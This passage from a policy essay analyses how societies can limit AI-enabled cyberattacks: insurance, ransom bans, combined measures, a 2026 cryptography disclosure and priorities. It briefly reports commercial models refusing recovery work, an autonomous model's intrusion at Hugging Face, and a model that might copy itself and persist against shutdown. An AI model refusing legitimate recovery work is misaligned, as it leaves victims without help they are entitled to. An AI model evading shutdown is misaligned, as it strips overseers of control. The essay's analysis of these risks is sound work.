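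Suppose that the available specialists can restore ten companies like the invented manufacturer at a time, each in eight days. If attackers hit ten companies, each loses $34 million. If they hit 40 on the same day, the last ten aren't restored until day 32. The average outage rises to 20 days and the average loss to $70 million, so four times as many victims suffer more than eight times the total damage. The average damage per successful attack therefore rises with the number of attacks that succeed at the same time.

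Franco makes a similar point about public emergencies. The United States has long relied on unaffected regions to help a region in trouble, but an AI-enabled attack could cause crises in many regions at once. He wants towns to have local stocks of food, fuel and medicine, trained volunteers, and hospitals that can treat many casualties even when computer systems are impaired. He cites Sweden and Taiwan as having done more of this than the United States. Most of these preparations would also help in a flood or a blackout, which makes them easier to justify while the size of the AI threat is uncertain.

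Governments also have to decide how far to take charge of the response to an attack. A comment in RUSI's *Cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover threatens to hit British economic growth* (2025) observes that officials would presumably have taken over if armed men had seized the company's factory. In a cyberattack, they tend to be "in the room" as observers. A more active role would let them decide which victims get scarce specialists first, which now depends largely on who has a contract.

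AI may relieve the shortage of specialists. AI agents sometimes contained an attack in the tests on simulated networks, but containing an attack is a different job from rebuilding thousands of computers afterwards. An agent might have reinstalled Maersk's PCs faster than people did, but it could not have supplied the missing domain-controller data. An organisation that plans to rely on AI in an emergency should check in advance that staff can reach the model when their own network is down, and that it will not refuse the work, as commercial models did at Hugging Face.

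### Insurance and its exclusions

Insurance pays for damage and can reduce it, because insurers often supply specialists and may demand good backups before they sell a policy. At the Colonial hearing, Senator Ron Johnson suggested that private auditors certify companies' security and that insurers base their prices on the results. He thought this would keep up with new threats better than government standards would.

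Whether an insurance policy pays out can depend on who carried out the attack. After NotPetya, some insurers refused claims, arguing that it was an act of war. Merck sued, and New Jersey courts ruled in 2022 and 2023 that the war exclusion in its property insurance did not apply to such an attack. Lloyd's of London has since required cyber policies in its market to exclude the most serious attacks by states. But Britain and the United States did not blame Russia for NotPetya until February 2018, nearly eight months after it spread (Fortune, 2018). A victim insured under the newer rules might wait as long to learn whether it is covered.

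It is also uncertain whether insurance covers AI losses. *RAND Read The Filings* (Hinton, 2026) describes a study of American insurers' policy documents by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND, who found that some insurers exclude AI losses but most don't mention them. Under those policies, the insurer and the customer are left to dispute coverage after a loss. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Erin Kenneally, who runs a company that supplies insurers with evidence on AI risks, thinks insurers are removing AI coverage from policies faster than they are adding it.

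These exclusions may matter less for break-ins if they concern the customer's own use of AI and not the attacker's. A loosely worded one could still cause trouble, because victims often can't tell whether an attacker used AI. Insurers also have difficulty identifying AI's role. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports the insurer's finding that many AI-related losses end up under cyber, product liability or directors' liability claims, and that most insurers can't yet track them. Until they can, they will struggle to set a fair price.

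### Losses too large for insurers

Insurers depend on their customers not all claiming at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance a year of a $34 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, totalling $340 million. It will receive more than 20 claims in a year less than once every 500 years. Now suppose all the customers use the same software, and once a century an attack on it reaches them all. The average is still ten claims a year, but in the year of the attack the insurer owes $34 billion, equal to 100 years of average claims.

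Insurers call this accumulation. *Swiss Re* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, concluded that extreme cyber accumulation is by definition more than the private sector can cover. The arithmetic supports this conclusion, although Swiss Re has an interest in governments taking over the worst risks.

In a government backstop, insurers pay losses up to some limit and the state pays most of the rest. The United States has had one for terrorism since 2002, and supporters of a cyber version treat it as a model. The main objection is that companies may take less care if taxpayers bear the worst losses. A government could reduce both that problem and its own costs by covering only organisations with separated networks and tested offline backups.

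Nobody knows how often such a scheme would have to pay out. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about AI risks over the next five years. On average, the experts gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks a greater than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as losses above $100 billion or more than a million deaths, even if organisations took practical precautions. That category also includes biological weapons, so insurers can't use the figure to price cyber insurance.

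Governments improvise when they have no agreed scheme, as Britain did when it guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to support JLR's suppliers. A loan guarantee costs taxpayers nothing if the borrower repays, and this one addressed the suppliers' biggest worry, running out of cash. But other large companies may now expect the same help, which a small firm can't expect if its failure would go unnoticed.

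### Should victims be allowed to pay?

Blount decided on the evening of the attack to negotiate, and Colonial paid 75 bitcoins, worth about $4.4 million, the next day. The FBI and CISA advise against paying. Payments reward the criminals, and victims have no guarantee that the key will work or that the criminals will not return. Senator Rob Portman told the hearing that criminals would have little incentive to attack if no one paid.

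Each victim faces a different calculation. If an outage costs $3 million a day, a ransom of $4.4 million is worth paying if it shortens the outage by a day and a half. Blount did not know how badly Colonial had been damaged and worried about fuel for ambulances and airports. He said the decryption key worked but was "not a perfect tool". Colonial also had good backups, so nobody can tell how much time the payment saved. The Justice Department later recovered 63.7 of the bitcoins, and Blount thought Colonial's early contact with the police might have made this possible.

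A ban on ransom payments would remove the victim's choice in order to protect future victims. North Carolina and Florida already forbid public bodies to pay, and in July 2025 the British government announced plans for a similar ban covering public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. A British company in Colonial's position would have to manage without the attackers' decryption key. Supporters hope that criminals will stop attacking organisations that can't pay.

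Opponents of a ban on ransom payments expect some victims to pay secretly, which would deprive the police of the kind of information that helped in the Colonial Pipeline case. Criminals might also test the ban by attacking a hospital and waiting to see whether it pays. An exemption for emergencies would save patients, but criminals would then know which organisations are still worth attacking. AI weakens the case for a ban a little further, because a group that spends only a few hundred dollars per attempt can profit even if very few victims pay.

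Bans on ransom payments are easier to defend where victims can recover without the decryption key. If the manufacturer could be running again in eight days using backups and in seven using the key, the key would save it only one day, worth $3 million. A government could therefore pay for backups at hospitals and councils and introduce the ban once the backups work.

### Secrets, machines and lives

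Backups don't help with stolen data, because the thief still has a copy. Colonial's data was, in Blount's words, "retrieved very quickly", but nobody can prove that the criminals made no other copy. Organisations can't replace a stolen medical history, weapon design or informant's name as they can a password, so they have to act before an attack by deleting the data they no longer need and limiting access to the rest to a few accounts.

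An attack on control systems can break machines, as Stuxnet did, and replacing them can be slow. A large electricity transformer can take more than a year to build. Utilities can keep spares or agree to share them. They can also fit mechanical safety devices, such as valves that open under pressure regardless of the computer's commands.

The Cyber Monitoring Centre noted that the attack on JLR threatened thousands of people's jobs but did not endanger lives, as attacks on the health service might. In June 2024, ransomware stopped most of the work of Synnovis, a company that tests blood for hospitals in London, and hospitals postponed more than 10,000 appointments. King's College Hospital later confirmed that a long wait for a blood test result, caused by the attack, was one of the factors that contributed to a patient's death. The laboratory's computers eventually recovered, but for a patient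 who needs a result within the hour, the only useful preparation is a second laboratory that can take the sample that day.

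## Weighing the three kinds of measure against each other

In the invented example, AI raised the expected annual harm from $100 million to $277 million. To undo the rise through a single factor, a government would have to cut that factor by about 64%, because $100 million is 36% of $277 million. For instance, the success rate would have to fall from 7% to 2.5%, or the damage per success from $2.2 million to about $790,000. Cutting three factors by about 29% each would also be enough, since 0.71 × 0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.36.

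### Why equal cuts don't settle the choice

Because the factors multiply, a 1% cut in any of them saves the same amount, about $2.8 million a year. Each cut is measured relative to the factor's current value, so lowering the success rate from 7% to 6% is a 14% cut and saves about $40 million. To get the most protection for its money, a government should look for the factor where the next 1% cut costs least.

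Early improvements usually cost less than later ones. Suppose $10 million a year halves any factor, and costs rise along the same curve as in the Gordon–Loeb example. Cutting one factor by 64% then costs about $17.7 million, while cutting three factors by 29% costs about $4 million each, or $12.1 million in total. This is a reason to spread money across the three kinds of measure, but it is a weak reason if one kind is far cheaper than the others.

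Cost alone is a poor guide when different people pay and the protection lasts for different lengths of time.

| | Upstream measures | Defensive measures | Damage limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm they can reduce | Only what AI adds | All harm from break-ins | All harm that is reversible |
| Who has to act | A few developers | Every software maker and operator | Every operator, and governments |
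| Speed | Immediate for the developer's own model | Hours for a patch, years for old equipment | Months for backups and drills |
| Durability | Until a similar model spreads | As long as staff maintain them | As long as staff maintain and rehearse them |
| Who pays first | Developers, and customers who lose access | Operators and volunteer maintainers | Operators, insurers and taxpayers |

Upstream measures alone undo the rise only if they work perfectly. If safeguards stop half of the attackers who want the model, the damage is still $189 million, and the success rate and the damage per success would each have to fall by about 27% to bring it down to $100 million.

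Measures can also fail together. Suppose a government uses two measures, each of which halves the harm when it works but has a 20% chance of failing completely. If the failures are independent, expected harm is about $100 million, with a 4% chance that both fail and the full $277 million remains. If the measures always fail together, expected harm rises only to $111 million, but the chance of that outcome rises to 20%.

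A single cause can make several measures fail at once. A thief with an administrator's login may be able to switch off the security software and delete the backups. A company that uses one AI provider both to guard its network and to help rebuild it could lose both services on the same day, as foreign customers of Anthropic might have in June. The release of an open-weight model weakens the limits on similar closed models but does not affect an offline backup. Combining different kinds of measure therefore gives some protection that adding more of one kind does not.

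### How one measure changes the value of another

In the equation, each cut makes the next one less valuable. The first 29% cut saves $80 million, the second $57 million and the third $40 million. In practice, though, some measures make others more valuable.

A developer that withholds a model from everyone delays attackers and defenders alike. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and a new model raises the share that each side can find from 10% to 50%. With the earlier formula for flaws open to attackers, and the same assumption that the two sides search independently, the delay works out like this:

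| Who has the model during the delay | Open flaws during the delay | Open flaws just after attackers get the model |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 9 | 45 |
| Defenders, who fix everything they find | 5 | 25 |
| Defenders, who fix one in eight of the extra flaws they find | 8.5 | 42.5 |

Giving defenders early access cuts the later danger by nearly half if they fix the vulnerabilities they find. It hardly helps if they fix only one in eight, which is about the share of Project Glasswing's open-source reports that maintainers had patched by November. Money for maintainers therefore makes delaying wider release more useful, because they can fix more vulnerabilities in the extra time.

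If new models arrived less often, defenders would also have more time for testing, even if every capability eventually reached attackers. Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* argues that attackers can try out a new tool and keep what works, while defenders have to test anything that might interrupt business. A shop's AI security system might work well for ten months and then mistake the rush of online orders on Cyber Monday for an attack.

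The institute also points out that automating a step attackers already find easy has little effect. The largest effects come when AI can do all the steps that hold back a particular kind of attack. An upstream limit can therefore be useful even if it covers only one step, as long as attackers need that step and can't easily do it themselves.

Good recovery can reduce the number of attacks as well as their cost. Suppose backups lower the damage per attack by 29% and also cut the share of victims who pay a ransom from 30% to 15%, which halves the criminals' income. If a fifth of the groups then give up, total harm falls by 43%, to about $158 million. But the remaining groups might attack more often, concentrate on victims without backups, or threaten to publish stolen data instead of locking it. The deterrent effect is plausible, but a government shouldn't count on it when deciding whether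 the backups are worth their price.

Preventing attacks can also make organisations less careful about security. Golden Gate Institute describes "thermostatic effects", in which more attacks lead victims to improve their security. Conversely, if upstream limits kept attacks rare for two years, many organisations might put off replacing old systems and so be poorly prepared when a capable open-weight model arrived.

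### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced a discovery about encryption that called for all three kinds of measure. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, and it is secure only as long as certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in a reasonable time. In a joint statement, the two companies wrote that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026).

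The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so organisations cannot fix them by correcting code and have to switch to other algorithms. NIST's post-quantum standards already provide replacements that run on ordinary phones and computers but should resist even a large quantum computer. The companies say these standards use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. The announcement is easy to confuse with four papers that Anthropic had published on 30 November. Alexander Martin (2026) explains in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one of those papers described a theoretical quantum attack on two of the new standards, but that the attack would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe.

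The companies' upstream response was to keep their methods and the names of the algorithms secret. They told the US government about the weaknesses, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

For defence, both companies brought forward their move to the new standards by several years, to the first half of 2027. Other organisations have longer. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that an executive order earlier in the year moved the US federal government's deadline from 2035 to 2030. If another country or company turned the weaknesses into a working attack at the end of 2028 (an illustrative date), Anthropic and OpenAI would already have been safe for about 18 months, while an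 organisation that finished its move at the end of 2030 would be exposed for two years.

The NCSC confirmed parts of this account. Alexander Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, quotes the agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, as saying that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. Whitehouse saw "no immediate threat" and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. The agency kept its existing deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems, but Whitehouse stressed that meeting it was not optional.

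OpenAI and Anthropic kept their cryptography research secret, which left outsiders guessing about it. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes how speculation grew increasingly dire in the absence of information, and included fears that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*, the cryptographer Eamonn Postlethwaite of King's College London said the explanation could be a better attack for ordinary computers, a better attack for quantum computers, or an advance that would make quantum computers easier to build. No public information made any of these more likely than the others.

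Postlethwaite added that all three would be good reasons to adopt the new standards. Withholding the details therefore harms defenders less than it would with an ordinary software flaw, because they can install the replacement without knowing what is wrong with the original. But they have less information about which systems to change first. Matthew Prince, whose company Cloudflare had been briefed, advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). A very large share of existing systems use one or the other, so his advice gives an organisation little help in setting priorities.

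### Should the research have stopped?

The Trump administration also asked AI companies to pause this line of research, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). Over the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. The companies had not cracked encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. This alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government. It is unclear whether all three companies paused. On 8 December, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the agency was disputing accounts that it had requested a pause.

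The case for a pause is that nobody can steal a discovery that hasn't been made yet. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could take the companies' work and use it to speed its own progress. If a foreign state would otherwise have needed three more years to find the weaknesses, stealing the work would save it those years.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports care over what researchers disclose and when, but argues against slowing the research itself (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). Cryptographers trust a system because it has survived serious attempts to break it, so fewer attempts would give them less reason to trust it. She also doubts that anyone can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that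 sells encryption products, and the AI companies that cite her have their own reasons to keep working.

The companies have not said whether they found the same weaknesses, but two discoveries within months of each other support her view that others could follow. Her argument is also easier to accept when a replacement is ready, as it was here, because defenders can then act on an early discovery. It would be weaker for a flaw with no known remedy. The officials' concern about theft also remains. Whether the research helped defenders more than it endangered them depends on how soon a rival would have found the weaknesses and how well the companies protect their work, and outsiders cannot judge either.

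### Data that someone has already copied

New encryption protects only data sent or stored after the change. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information in the hope of reading it later, and defenders cannot re-encrypt those copies.

The danger depends on how long the data has to stay secret. If an organisation handles information that is sensitive for ten years and finishes the move at the end of 2030, its old encryption has to hold until the end of 2040. If it finishes in mid-2027, the old encryption has to hold only until mid-2037. A faster move also reduces how much data an adversary can collect, but it doesn't protect messages already sent.

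Staff can limit the damage from those messages by making them less useful before anyone can read them. They can work out what they sent under the old encryption, replace passwords and access codes, change plans that depended on secrecy, and warn or relocate people whose identities might come out. These steps don't help with a medical history or a diplomat's frank opinion of an ally. For that kind of information, keeping the method secret itself limits the damage, because some old secrets become less harmful with each extra year.

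The new standards should not take money from other security work. The NCSC's Richard Horne said that most users still need to improve their overall resilience and should take "a measured approach" to the change. Many users will barely notice the change. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and that automatic updates will bring it to people who use reputable services. The cost will fall mostly on organisations with equipment too old to update. Chris Hickman of Keyfactor, a security vendor, told Otto that critical infrastructure operators and others short of money or staff will have the most trouble keeping pace.

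### RAND's framework for government decisions

Governments have tools beyond deadlines and requests to AI companies. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, sets out questions to guide decisions in seven areas: private-sector engagement, diplomacy, law enforcement, finance, commerce, the military and intelligence. It groups measures by the type of government action rather than by the factor they reduce, as the equation does.

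The cryptography case shows why both are useful. Private-sector engagement covers the companies' reports to the government. Intelligence agencies can try to find out whether another state knows of the weaknesses and whose data it has collected. The United States told Britain about the weaknesses through classified channels, and Britain then warned its own organisations. Commerce could include purchasing rules, such as the requirement that new US national security systems use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. Police and financial regulators have little to do here, but in a ransomware case they could trace the payments and arrest the recipients.

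Hodgson and colleagues wrote before any model had completed The Last Ones, when the capabilities and timing of AI-enabled attacks were much less certain. They recommended practising with simulated crises, giving the government more AI experts and better access to AI, making critical infrastructure more resilient, and using AI responsibly in defence. All four would still have been worthwhile if AI had progressed more slowly. The need for experts looks greater now, because VandeHei describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the most advanced models.

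A list of questions can keep a government from overlooking a tool, but officials still have to decide which to pay for first. Others can check their reasoning only if they make those decisions in the open. VandeHei writes that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and he compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". He approves of the result, but companies can't plan around rules they have never seen, and the public can't tell whether officials applied them fairly.

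### Which should come first?

In *Does the digital security equilibrium hold under AI?*, Ciaran Martin, the former head of the NCSC, asks why cyberattacks have caused so much harm but no true catastrophe. He gives three reasons: societies don't leave human safety entirely to computers, only a few capable groups have the most destructive tools, and defenders can use the same technology as attackers. Damage limitation helps to preserve the first of these conditions, upstream measures the second, and defence the third.

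He is most worried about the spread of destructive tools, which is also the best argument for putting limits on capabilities first. An operation like Stuxnet took years of preparation, skilled people and some luck. The states that could manage it had a lot to lose and thought carefully before acting. A terrorist group with the same tools might be less cautious. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, adds in Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped* that there is no past data on such new systems and that society can't wait for a disaster and then correct the mistake. A few developers can also act in days, while millions of organisations need years to strengthen their defences. Dario Amodei's proposal to let the government block releases would rely on this advantage in speed.

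Tom Uren replies that offensive capabilities have already spread too far to contain. That is persuasive about the models criminals used in autumn 2026, but much less so about the next generation. A better objection is that withholding a whole model also withholds its benefits. John Halstead of GovAI told Transformer that cyberattacks have done fairly modest damage by global standards: about $10 billion for NotPetya, possibly the costliest ever, and usually hundreds of millions for other very large attacks. If damage stayed at that level, a long delay to a valuable technology could cost more than the attacks it prevented. But those losses occurred when only a few highly capable groups could carry out the most destructive attacks, so they are weak evidence about a world in which many more can.

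The main support for putting defence first comes from the NCSC, which found that good practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen. Good practice also stops attacks that don't use AI. Bruce Schneier made a longer-term argument to Transformer, saying that attackers and defenders can both find vulnerabilities, but defenders fix the ones they find. He imagines software tools that use AI to remove flaws before a product goes on sale. Golden Gate Institute agrees that tools for finding flaws favour defenders who use them before release, and notes that the world spends considerably more on cyber defence than on attack.

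Schneier called the period before that future "kind of scary". AI systems told to break into a network did poorly when he spoke in 2025, but models have since solved Zero Energy. The weak point in his argument is the claim that defenders fix the flaws they find, since many of those in Glasswing's reports remain unfixed. Average spending also does little to protect a poorly defended town council, because the fastest attackers can choose to target the slowest defenders. Putting defence first therefore makes most sense if much of the money goes to repairs and to organisations that can't protect themselves.

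George Franco, the retired US Army officer who wants towns to prepare for widespread outages, comes closest to putting resilience first. Ciaran Martin's examples show the benefits. When Britain's air traffic control system failed in August 2023, the disruption was enormous, but backup communications and manual flying helped every plane already in the air land safely. Trains should likewise stop when signals fail, whatever the cause. Martin calls keeping such protections "a straightforward choice", and a society can do so without knowing who will attack or what AI model they will have.

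The choice is harder in healthcare, which he calls the glaring exception. A hospital can't pause an operation as safely as a railway can stop a train. Resilience also does little once secrets are stolen, and specialists can't rebuild every network at once after a wave of attacks. These limits are reasons to prevent more break-ins at hospitals and protect secret data in advance, but not to neglect backups elsewhere.

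### How the ranking depends on the attacker

A capable state needs a commercial model less than most attackers do. One expert consulted by Golden Gate Institute said that espionage groups and states generally lack only intelligence about a target, whereas ransomware groups are limited by their technical ability. Against such states, defence and resilience for critical systems should therefore come before general limits on what customers can do with a model. Protection against theft is the exception, because states are the attackers most able to steal a model's weights or an unpublished discovery. Evidence that a state had used a restricted model to enter a system it couldn't enter before would make limits on models a higher priority. So would similar evidence about small states, many of which can't match today's criminal gangs but might with AI.

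A serious conflict would make resilience a higher priority. Ciaran Martin cites a US assessment that China could launch devastating attacks on American infrastructure but is unlikely to do so without a major escalation. If China stopped holding back, being able to run power and water systems manually would become urgent.

Defence should come first against criminal groups, which look for easy targets. Another of the institute's experts said that when a cheap exploit appears, ransomware groups scan the internet, attack everyone who is vulnerable, and run out of victims within a couple of weeks. An organisation that patches within days may avoid these attacks entirely. Recovery would deserve more of the money if investigators found that most new victims already had good basic controls, and account checks and bans would deserve more if most groups relied on the newest closed models. However,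 the NCSC's description of cheap open-weight models weakens the case for spending more on checks and bans.

The threat of prison or lost income doesn't deter an autonomous model. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the developer controlled the models and could switch them off, so better isolation and monitoring would have been the most direct protection. Upstream measures rank first as long as developers have that control. They would become much less effective if a model could copy itself to outside computers and keep running there. Defenders would then have to block its access, and computing companies would have to shut it down. Ciaran Martin dismissed Amodei's warning about a swarm of AI agents partly because it didn't explain how the swarm would persist. The most useful evidence on whether a model could persist would be a controlled test in which one obtained computing power and kept it while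 people tried to take it away.
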